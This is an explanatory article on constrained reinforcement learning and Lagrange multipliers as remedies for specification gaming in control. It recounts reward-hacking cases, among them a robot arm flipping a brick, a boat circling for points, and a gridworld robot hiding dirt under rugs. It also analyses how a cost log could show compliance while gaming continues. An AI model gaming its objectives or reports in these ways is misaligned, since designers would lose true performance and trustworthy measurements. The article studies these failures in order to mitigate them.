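# Constrained reinforcement learning as a guard against specification gaming in continuous control

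## Summed rewards, constraints and Lagrange multipliers

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping other quantities, such as collisions or strain on a joint, within set limits. Engineers developed it mainly to make robots and vehicles safer and to avoid having to tune penalties. The limits might also prevent some specification gaming, an older problem in which a program scores well on the reward as written but misses what the designer wanted. How much they prevent depends on what they limit, how training enforces them, and whether they match what the designer meant to forbid.

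### Agents, returns and specification gaming

The learner in reinforcement learning, the *agent*, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. In continuous control the states and actions are themselves real numbers: joint angles, velocities, motor torques. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each possible action. One run of the policy from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards on that trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

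J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy and E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces. Training adjusts the policy to raise J, so any feature of the behaviour that leaves J unchanged has no effect on learning.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call this reward hacking. It can occur only when the proxy reward, on which the agent trains, differs from the true objective, which the designer cares about.

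Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and press it onto another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movement almost never produces a stack. So they added rewards for partial success: 0.125 when the fingers were near the first brick and 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table. The finished stack earned 1.00. They reasoned that a brick could only be that high above the table if the arm was holding it. During development, however, one version of the grasping reward measured height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the agent could raise by turning the brick upside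 down without grasping it.

Popov and colleagues observed this gaming directly and published a video of it, but they did not count how often it occurred. They addressed it by reworking the reward and starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, without using a constraint. A policy trained in that project stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starts.

Such exploits also occur with methods more recent than those of 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gathers 26 accounts from across machine learning, most of them first-hand, and reports that experienced developers now expect most reward functions to contain loopholes. The accounts show how varied these surprising behaviours are, but they can't be used to estimate how common they are. A fair number of the behaviours arise from adding rewards together.

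### Why a sum invites gaming

The reward for a walking robot typically includes terms for forward speed and staying upright, with deductions for energy use and hard footfalls. Because these terms are added together, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. If each unit of speed adds 1 and a stumble subtracts 2, three extra units of speed offset a stumble and leave a net gain of 1. The designer may have regarded stumbling as unacceptable at any speed, but a sum can't express that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for coverage and hovers near the users it serves, draining its battery to a dangerous level.

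Another weakness is that a reward given each time an event occurs can add up to more than the reward for the goal that the event was meant to lead to. A single reward of 100 is worth less than a reward of 1 per step in any episode longer than 100 steps. Discounting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), which is again 100. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI researchers used as a test in 2016. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but its score was on average 20 percent above that of human players. Similarly, agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that were rewarded for damaging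 enemy shields, which grow back, let the shields recover and damaged them again.

The robot arm case resembles these, except that some agents failed to maximise even the reward they were given. Popov and colleagues found that these agents held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before any stacking reward arrived. Yet a stacked brick earns a reward of 1.00 per step and a held one at most half of that, so stacking was the better policy even under the reward as written. The arm had stopped at a mediocre policy that every small change seemed to make worse, whereas the boat had found a true maximum of the wrong objective. Limits on behaviour are a plausible remedy for the boat, but they could as easily make it harder for the arm to get from its policy to a better one.

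Intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*, as Krakovna and colleagues note. A potential-based scheme assigns a value to every state, and the agent gains reward when that value rises and loses it when the value falls. A boat then gains nothing by collecting the same rewards lap after lap, since each lap ends where it began. But this only preserves the best policy under the final objective, so it doesn't help when that objective is itself wrong, as with the height of the brick's bottom face.

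According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), Skalse and colleagues showed that nobody can rule out reward hacking without either restricting the set of possible policies or limiting how hard the agent optimises. This is a more general reason to use constraints, since they restrict the set of policies.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

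A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the setting described so far: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The *constrained* Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. A cost function gives a number at every step, just as the reward does. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the problem for a single cost:

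maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where C(π) is the expected sum of costs over an episode and d is the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations in the field. They put its popularity down to the fact that C has the same mathematical structure as J, so that algorithms built to estimate returns can estimate costs as well.

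When a cost has a limit instead of being deducted from the reward, no amount of extra reward makes up for exceeding the limit, and reducing the cost further below it brings no benefit. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this suits safety requirements because they usually have a saturation point. Past a certain distance from an obstacle, for example, more distance makes a robot no safer in any useful sense. Under such a limit, the walking robot can still stumble more in exchange for speed, but only up to the permitted number of stumbles.

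To solve the constrained problem, most algorithms turn it into a contest over a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The policy is chosen to maximise L, and λ is chosen to minimise it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy keeps within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. A policy that does best against the worst possible λ is therefore the best policy that respects the limit. In practice the order is reversed. *SGPC* (2026), a recent paper on safe robot learning, gives the usual form, in which the algorithm looks for the λ that minimises the best achievable L. For any given λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, because λd does not depend on the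 policy.

Training alternates between the two:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Average the costs to estimate C.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + K(C − d)), where K is a small step size.
4. Change the policy a little in the direction that raises J − λC.
5. Start again with the new policy.

With K = 0.01, a limit of 25 and a current multiplier of 0.5, a batch with an average cost of 40 raises λ to 0.65, and a batch with an average cost of 20 lowers it to 0.45. The weight on the cost therefore keeps rising as long as the average cost exceeds the limit. Stooke and colleagues train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because a single network that predicted r − λc would go out of date whenever λ changed. They also divide the objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause a violent change in the policy.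 The multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so the two can oscillate together. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continue the work on damping these oscillations.

### A learned multiplier and a fixed penalty

At any one moment, step 4 is the same as training with a penalty, but the designer chooses the acceptable cost and training searches for the penalty weight w. With a fixed penalty, the designer has to choose w, train on r − wc, and find out afterwards how much cost results.

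Achiam objects to the fixed weight for two reasons. First, nobody can work out in advance which weight corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty can prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, a weight that gives good behaviour at the end of training does not guarantee it during training. An argument from Stooke and colleagues supports the first objection. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the best policy within the limit stays the same, but the correct multiplier becomes ten times as large. A designer who kept the old fixed weight would then have a penalty ten times too weak.

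Measurements give that complaint limited support. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five tasks and reports, for each task, the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty. That value was 1 in a toy task called DarkRoom, 10 in a driving task and a running task, and 30 in another navigation task and another running task. The spread is thirtyfold overall but only threefold among the four tasks with simulated robots, which is about the ratio between neighboring values in the sweep. The sweep measures how much penalty each task tolerates, but a designer who wants to meet a particular limit needs to know which multiplier will achieve it.

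*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) gives clearer evidence in favour of learned multipliers. The agent with learned multipliers broke its operating limits less often, and by smaller margins, than agents with fixed ones. The training curves also show that Achiam's second complaint applies to multipliers too. Early in training, when the multipliers were still low, the agent followed the demand for power closely but broke the limits. It stayed within them only as the multipliers grew. For some tasks, no fixed weight produces the behaviour the designer wants.

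These experiments recorded returns and costs but did not test whether an agent was gaming its reward. They are evidence about how well multipliers enforce a limit, and any benefit against gaming is an inference. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) objects that if the reward fails to capture the true objective, an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack the reward. In the robot arm example, a limit on the gripper's force would not have stopped the arm from flipping the brick, but a requirement that the brick's top face stay above its bottom face would have. Krakovna and colleagues list that condition among the things a fuller specification should contain, but they could identify it only because the flip had already happened.

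Achiam reports a broader form of this criticism. People have to write the cost functions too and can get them wrong, so constraints may only move the problem of stating one's intentions from the reward to the costs. He replies that separating what to do from what to avoid should make instructions easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another, whereas a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. He presents this as a conjecture. It is reasonable, but it fits prohibitions that hold across many tasks better than it fits an odd loophole in a single reward.

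### Two gaits and one limit

A small example shows what the multiplier does and how a limit on total cost can still allow unwanted behavior. Suppose a legged robot has learned two gaits, and the cost limit is 25. Gait A earns a return of 100 at a cost of 40 in every episode, while gait B earns 70 at a cost of 10. Gait A is 15 over the limit and gait B is 15 under it, so with multiplier λ the Lagrangian is 100 − 15λ for A and 70 + 15λ for B.

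| λ | L for gait A | L for gait B | Better gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | A |
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 77.5 | A |
| 1 | 85 | 85 | tie |
| 1.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 | B |

With a fixed penalty weight λ below 1, the robot should always use A, which breaks the limit. With λ above 1, it should always use B, which leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused. At λ = 1, A and B score equally.

Now suppose the multiplier is learned, starting from zero with K = 0.02, and, for simplicity, that the robot switches completely to the better gait each time. Gait A exceeds the cost limit by 15, so λ rises by 0.3 per round until it reaches 1.2. The robot then switches to gait B, which is 15 under the limit, and λ drops back to 0.9. The robot returns to gait A, and the two gaits alternate from then on. No single round meets the limit exactly, but averaged over many rounds the robot uses each gait half the time, for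 a return of 85 and a cost of exactly 25.

That mixture solves the constrained problem. If the robot chooses gait A with probability p, its expected return is 70 + 30p and its expected cost is 10 + 30p. The cost reaches 25 at p = ½, where the return is 85, compared with 70 for gait B alone. The minimum over λ of the larger of the two Lagrangians is also 85, so minimising over λ gives the correct optimal return as long as the robot may mix gaits.

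Half of the robot's episodes nevertheless have a cost of 40, far above the limit. If the cost counts hard impacts on the knee joints, the robot takes 40 of them in half of its episodes and still satisfies the constraint, because the constraint applies to an average. The cost is a sum, like the reward, so it allows the same trade-off that made the reward easy to game, with gentle episodes offsetting rough ones. The same can happen within one episode, where a limit of 25 allows 25 light knocks whether they are spread over a minute or come in one short burst.

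### Kinds of constraint

A *cumulative constraint* limits the expected total cost, as in the CMDP. Designers who dislike the half-and-half robot can constrain the total in other ways, which give quite different robots when applied to the two gaits. Wachi and colleagues list a version in which every episode must stay within the limit with probability 1. Achiam mentions two softer ones: a chance constraint, which caps the probability of exceeding the limit, and a constraint on the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over some worst fraction of episodes.

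| Requirement | Largest permitted share of gait A | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 50% | 85 |
| At most 10% of episodes cost more than 25 | 10% | 73 |
| Worst 10% of episodes cost at most 25 on average | 5% | 71.5 |
| Every episode costs at most 25 | 0% | 70 |

The price of certainty is 15 units of return, and most of that goes on the first tightening.

A *per-step constraint* applies at every moment, like a ceiling on motor torque, so staying well under the limit at one step does not make up for exceeding it at another. Wachi and colleagues distinguish limits that must hold on average at each step from limits that must hold with certainty, and fixed limits from limits that vary, such as the speed limit along a road. Benchmarks often contain a rule of this kind that nobody thinks of as a constraint. For instance, the standard simulated humanoid's episode ends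 early if its torso sinks below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed that rule, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly ever touching the ground. Batra and colleagues' algorithm searched for a variety of gaits as well as reward, so the result does not measure gaming, but it does show how much odd behaviour a single per-step limit had been preventing.

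Per-step limits can be rewritten as limits on a total. *FISAR* (2020) does this by setting the cost to 1 at each step that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, then adding up the costs without discounting over an episode of finite length. If the permitted total is zero, no step may break the rule. If it is a small positive number, some violations are allowed, but their probability is still limited, because the probability that an episode contains any violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to obtain a guarantee on the probability of violation from an ordinary cumulative constraint, and notes that the converse does not hold. For example, a robot that breaks the rule in one episode out of twenty, for 100 steps each time, has a 5% chance of violation and an expected 5 violations per episode. It would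 meet a cap of 5% on the probability but exceed a cap of 0.05 on the expected number by a factor of 100.

A *trajectory constraint* concerns a property of the whole path, such as its worst moment or the net distance covered. Net progress is the natural choice for the boat in the lagoon. The boat's score grew with every circle, but it got no further along the course, so requiring a minimum of progress would rule out circling, however many targets the boat hit. Constraints can also specify the order of events. Wachi and colleagues mention researchers who write constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequence. A designer could use it to require that the arm first lift the brick and eventually release it on top of the other.

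A *dynamics constraint* limits how the state may change from one step to the next, for example by capping the energy that a body gains. The seven main formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues attach costs to states and actions. Stooke and colleagues, as well as Achiam, define the cost on the state, action and next state together, so it can directly penalize an impossible transition. Hide-and-seek agents that Baker and colleagues trained in a physics simulator show why this might be useful. According to Dharna and colleagues, the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" on them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground. Seekers are supposed to find hiders, so the flaw was in the physics rather than the reward. A rule that horizontal force must come through contact with the ground would have addressed it.

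Designers sometimes ask for "trajectory consistency", a phrase with no settled definition. It can mean *smoothness*, so that successive actions or joint positions differ only slightly. It can mean *agreement with physics*, so that each state follows from the one before under real-world laws, even where the simulator is wrong. Or it can mean *closeness to trusted behaviour*, so that the path resembles those of a human demonstrator or an earlier policy that people have checked. Keeping the policy near a trusted one is a common defence against reward hacking, according to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*.

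These readings identify different behaviour. The arm that flipped its brick could do so in one smooth motion that broke no physical law, so only a comparison with ordinary stacking would have flagged it. Box surfing can also be smooth, but it violates physical law. A smoothness limit can flag behaviour that the designer would welcome. For example, a robot that trips and catches itself has to move abruptly, even though its movement is physically possible and serves the intended purpose.

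## A cleaning robot that hides dirt

Finding out how much gaming a constraint prevents requires measuring the true objective, which experiments with walking or driving robots seldom do. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a test small enough to allow it. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares and learns from a dirt sensor that it can fool. The states and actions are discrete, so this is not continuous control, but gaming can be measured directly because both the sensor's score and the amount of dirt actually thrown away are known for every episode.

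### The sensor and its two loopholes

The grid holds four pieces of dirt and one bin. At each of 40 steps, the robot moves one square, vacuums, or covers dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up dirt from the current square or, at the bin, drops off the piece the robot is carrying. The robot can carry only one piece at a time.

The proxy score is the number of squares that look clean, either because they are empty or because a rug covers them. The bin doesn't count, so the score starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true objective is the number of deliveries to the bin, up to four. The robot trains on the change in the score, so it earns 1 whenever it makes a dirty square look clean, whether by laying a rug or by picking up the dirt. Dropping the dirt into the bin earns nothing, because the square it came from already looks clean. The robot can therefore game the score by covering dirt or by picking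 it up and never delivering it.

Before training, Osei ran two scripted policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt averaged a score of 24.0 with no deliveries, and the one that delivered it averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries, so the sensor barely distinguishes them. The delivery policy also sometimes ran out of time. It raised the score by 3.9 on average but delivered only 3.6 pieces, so it finished roughly three episodes out of ten with dirt still on board. The counts don't distinguish a slow robot from one that ignores the bin.

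### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. The robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes, during training, a random one. Random moves rarely lead to reward on this grid, so Osei added potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the added reward for moving from s to s′ is

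F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the gridworld, Φ is minus the number of steps to the robot's next target. The target is normally the nearest dirt. If the robot is carrying dirt, the target is the bin and then the nearest remaining dirt. With the paper's scale of 0.2 and γ = 0.95, a robot five squares from its target earns 0.24 for a step closer, 0.05 for standing still and −0.14 for a step away.

Over an episode of T steps nearly all of this cancels, because the potential of each state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure:

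Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every policy starts from the same Φ(s₀), and if the episode never ends, the other term shrinks to zero. Shaping then adds the same constant to every policy's return and does not change how the policies rank. This is the reasoning behind Ng and colleagues' theorem that such shaping preserves the best policy.

A loop can still earn some shaping reward. A robot that steps from five squares away to four and back collects 0.24 and then −0.15. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theorem guarantees only that looping gives a policy no advantage over the others in total, which is weaker than guaranteeing that loops earn zero reward.

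Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the cancellation requires the potential to be zero in an episode's last state, even if the episode was cut off after a fixed number of steps. Osei cuts episodes off at 40 steps and defines Φ without such a reset. If the code also lacks one, a robot that ends an episode five squares from its next target loses 0.2 × 5 = 1, about as much as one clean-looking square is worth at that point. This distortion is modest, but it means the theorem doesn't fully support Osei's claim that shaping can't open a new gap between proxy and true objective.

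The theorem also does not describe what the robot learns on the way to the best policy. Suppose two pieces of dirt each lie three squares from the bin and two squares from each other. If the robot picks one up, its potential falls from 0 to −1.2, so the step earns 1 − 1.14 = −0.14. Covering the same piece earns 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The robot makes up the difference as it carries the dirt to the bin, but covering looks better until it has learned this.

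### A fixed penalty of 2

The cost function targets both exploits. It is 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, and 1 at the final step if the robot is still carrying a piece. The training reward is the change in the score plus shaping, minus λ times the cost, with λ = 2 throughout. In practice this is a fixed penalty, although Osei calls it a constrained method, because training neither sets a cost limit nor updates λ.

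Laying a rug raises the score by 1 and incurs the penalty at the same step, so, apart from shaping, it earns 1 − λ. Walking past the dirt earns 0. Covering the dirt therefore earns more than walking past it when λ is below 1, the same when λ is 1, and less when λ is above 1. At λ = 2, each rug lowers the robot's reward by 1.

The same multiplier is less effective against abandoned dirt, which the robot picks up but never delivers. The robot gains 1 at pickup, while the penalty comes only at the end of the episode and is discounted. If k steps remain, abandoning a piece is worth 1 − 2 × 0.95ᵏ, which is positive when k is 14 or more. So for most of the episode, picking up dirt and abandoning it is better for the robot than leaving it on the floor. To prevent this even for a piece picked up on the first step, λ would have to exceed 7.4. Delivering is still better when there is time, since it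 avoids the penalty and lets the robot collect another piece. But the network's inputs are only the state of each square, the robot's position and whether it is carrying anything, so the policy can't take into account how soon the penalty will come.

### Proxy equals true plus cost

Osei proves that, in any episode and for any policy, the gain in the proxy score equals the true reward plus the cost. These are plain totals without discounting or shaping. The proof follows each piece of dirt to the end of the episode:

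| What happens to the piece | Proxy gain | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is still carrying it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot never touches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy gain is the sum of the other two numbers, so the same is true of the totals for all four pieces. The published proof leaves out untouched dirt, which doesn't affect the result because that row is all zeros. The proof requires covered dirt to stay covered. If the robot could lift a rug and deliver the dirt under it, that piece would add 1 to each column, and the total proxy gain would no longer equal the sum of the other two totals.

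A bound follows by rearranging. If the cost in an episode is at most K, then

true = proxy − cost ≥ proxy − K

This bound holds in every episode, whereas the usual constrained problem limits only an average. It is relative to the proxy gain, though, and a robot that does nothing satisfies it with zero on both sides. Osei suggests enforcing K by ending the episode or disabling actions after K gaming events, but did not train an agent that way. The cap would need care, because a robot that has laid K rugs can still finish with dirt on board, which brings its cost to K + 1.

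The identity also explains why the penalty can work at all. Without discounting or shaping, the training return is

proxy − λ × cost = true + (1 − λ) × cost

At λ = 1 this equals the true objective. Osei stresses that the robot never receives the true reward directly, but the proxy and cost together contain the same information. A designer who can detect every rug and every piece left on board could have counted deliveries instead. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the harder case, in which the designer can't measure the gap.

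Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the same decomposition but don't assume that anyone can write down the cost. They express the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, which over a whole episode in the cleaning gridworld would be minus the cost. A neural network learns the correction from judgements about whether a trajectory from the current policy is better or worse than one from a trusted reference policy. Using simulated rather than human judgements, the method matched or beat every alternative they tried on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks. The designer doesn't have to foresee the exploit, but the judge has to recognise it, and a person may also miss dirt that a rug hides from the sensor.

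### What the two robots did

Osei trained one robot on the shaped proxy alone and another with the penalty, then ran each final policy without random actions. Both scored 23 out of 24 on the proxy, on which a robot that does nothing scores 20. The robot trained on the proxy alone laid two rugs and delivered nothing, while the penalised robot laid no rugs and delivered two pieces.

The paper then checks the identity against the same two runs. It gives the baseline a proxy gain of 2, a true reward of 0 and a cost of 2, and the penalised robot a proxy gain of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Both sets of numbers satisfy the identity, but each conflicts with something else in the paper.

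The penalised robot has a cost of 1 and no cover actions, so under the cost function it must have had one piece of dirt still on board at the final step. Osei nevertheless describes this policy as "free of concealment and abandonment behaviors entirely". The baseline starts at 20 and gains 2, which gives a score of 22, but the paper reports 23. If 23 is right, the baseline must also have picked up a third piece and kept it.

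| | Baseline, from its totals | Baseline, from its score of 23 | Penalised robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Delivered | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Still on board | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Untouched | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Final proxy score | 22 | 23 | 23 |

The discrepancy affects one of the paper's main claims, that the baseline discovered both exploits unaided. The totals show only covering, whereas the score of 23 would show abandonment as well. The penalty ended covering in either case. If the score is right, the penalty did not reduce abandonment, which stayed at one piece. That would fit the weak discounted penalty, though the robot may have run out of time, as the honest script sometimes did.

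### The penalty and the demonstrations

Besides having a penalty, the penalised robot differed from the baseline by training for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learning partly from demonstrations. Osei recorded 20 episodes of the honest script and filled half of every training batch with them. He used demonstrations because the robot can discover covering by chance with a single action, while delivery takes a long chain of correct ones.

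In an earlier version, the demonstrations shared a memory with the robot's own experience. The memory held 10,000 steps, so at 40 steps an episode, new experience replaced all the demonstrations within 250 episodes. The robot's true performance then fell back toward the baseline's. Osei treats this as a bug and moved the demonstrations to protected storage. The earlier version is also the paper's closest test of the penalty alone, and it suggests that the penalty by itself did not get the robot to clean. This is unsurprising, since a robot that touches nothing also incurs no penalty.

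The paper does not test the opposite case, demonstrations without a penalty, so it is unclear how much of the rise from zero deliveries to two came from the penalty. The evidence also comes from one layout and one final run per robot, with a cost function written for loopholes that the author had built in. It is reasonable to conclude that a large enough penalty removes a known exploit whose gain and cost occur together. The paper makes no claim about layouts the robot has not trained on.

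### Forgetting the second exploit

Suppose the designer had thought of rugs but overlooked abandoned dirt, so that the cost counts only covering. At λ = 2 the robot still has no reason to lay rugs. Without discounting, however, it earns 4 whether it delivers all four pieces or delivers three and drives around with the fourth, because the last delivery adds nothing to the score and skipping it no longer incurs a penalty. The robot can therefore game up to one piece in four again, and the bound weakens to true ≥ proxy − K − 1.

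The loss is limited to one piece only because the robot can't carry more. With room for four, it could pick up everything, score 24 and deliver nothing, at a recorded cost of zero. The original robot must empty itself before each new pickup, so the physics of the grid imposes the limit that appears to come from the cost function.

Osei did not run this variant, but if the penalised robot had repeated its final run under the shortened cost function, its recorded cost would have been 0 instead of 1. A designer reading the log would have seen full compliance, even though the robot had delivered only two of the three pieces it was credited with.

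### Hackable proxies

The cleaning gridworld is a special case because its cost function can close the gap completely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked how often a proxy is safe in general. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite order. In the gridworld, covering all four pieces gives a proxy gain of 4 and a true reward of 0, while delivering two and leaving two gives 2 for each. The proxy and the true reward rank these policies in opposite order, so the two reward functions are hackable.

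Their own example is also a cleaning robot, which can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can create ties between outcomes but never reverses their true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

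Their main theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, regardless of how the environment behaves. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and not constant on the full set must rank all its policies identically. A set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in it, in any state and any direction, gives another policy in the set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem unchanged.

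This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state-action pair, with the rewards as weights. These visit frequencies are called the policy's occupancy measure, so policies with equal return lie on a flat surface in the space of occupancy measures. If the surfaces for two reward functions cross at an angle, a step in some direction raises one return and lowers the other, and a small enough step always stays inside an open set.

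This limits what constraints can do. Suppose a policy that gives every action at least a small chance meets a limit on average cost with room to spare. Slightly altered versions of that policy also meet the limit, so the permitted policies contain an open set. By the same geometry, two reward functions that rank policies differently overall also differ on any open set, however small. A constraint with slack therefore can't make a hackable proxy unhackable. Tightening the limit removes bad policies, possibly the worst ones, but leaves reversals among those that remain. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because these sets also contain open sets.

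An outright ban, by contrast, requires the probability of covering to be exactly zero. Almost any small change to the policy breaks this rule, so the permitted set contains no open set. Under the ban, the proxy gain in the gridworld equals the true reward, plus 1 if the robot finishes with dirt on board. Deterministic policies have whole-number totals, so the extra 1 can make a worse policy tie with a better one but never overtake it. The proxy is therefore unhackable over deterministic policies, although it isn't equivalent to the true objective. It becomes hackable once policies may randomise. A robot that picks up one piece and keeps it gets a proxy gain of 1 and a true reward of 0. A robot that tosses a coin between delivering a piece and doing nothing averages ½ on both, so it is better on the true reward but worse on the proxy. If abandonment is also banned, the two totals are equal.

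Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original result missed: the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two non-constant reward functions rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse. The corrected result shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the one a designer has chosen may not be suitable.

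The theorem doesn't predict which policies training will produce. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They also concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a reversal between two policies equally whether or not a learner would ever reach them. The definition also doesn't measure how much is lost. If the cost in the cleaning gridworld never exceeds 1, the proxy remains hackable, but it can overstate the number of deliveries by at most one piece of dirt per episode.

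## Game characters specified by constraints

Osei's penalty dealt with two loopholes that the author had built into a small grid. Video-game developers have longer lists of requirements, and their characters move through continuous space. A computer-controlled character should reach its destination and look sensible on the way. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed writing such requirements as constraints instead of adding them to the reward. Roy and Girgis did the work as interns at La Forge, a research group at the game publisher Ubisoft. At the time, researchers used constrained reinforcement learning almost entirely for safety. The team wanted to use it to shorten reward design, which they considered slow and prone to reward hacking.

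### Searching for reward weights

They first tested how hard the usual approach was to use. In a simulated arena, a character had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. It received a fixed penalty for each requirement it broke at each step. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for 3 million steps on each combination.

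Keeping the marker in view hardly interfered with navigation. The character met that requirement at all seven weights and often navigated well at weights up to 2. But when the team added the lava requirement, only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced a character that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did, although that search alone took more than a billion steps of simulated experience.

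These results show that workable weights become harder to find as requirements accumulate, but they are weaker evidence that no such weights exist, because seven values per penalty leave wide gaps. The two pairs that worked were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, and the grid had no values in between, so the size of the workable region is unknown. The runs may also have been too short. Roy and colleagues later gave their constrained agent 10 million steps to learn five requirements but did not repeat the grid search at that length. They also concede that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would reduce the burden of finding weights.

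### Limits as shares of time

Like a weight, a sensible limit can be hard to guess. Roy and colleagues cite earlier experiments on simulated robots in which Zhang and colleagues first trained an agent without constraints, just to find the normal range of costs. To avoid that extra training, Roy and colleagues allowed only *indicator costs*, which are 1 at any step where the character shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise.

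If pₜ is the probability that the character shows the behaviour at step t, the expected discounted cost of an episode that runs from step 0 to step T is

C(π) = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γᵀp_T

The weights on these probabilities add up to

Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

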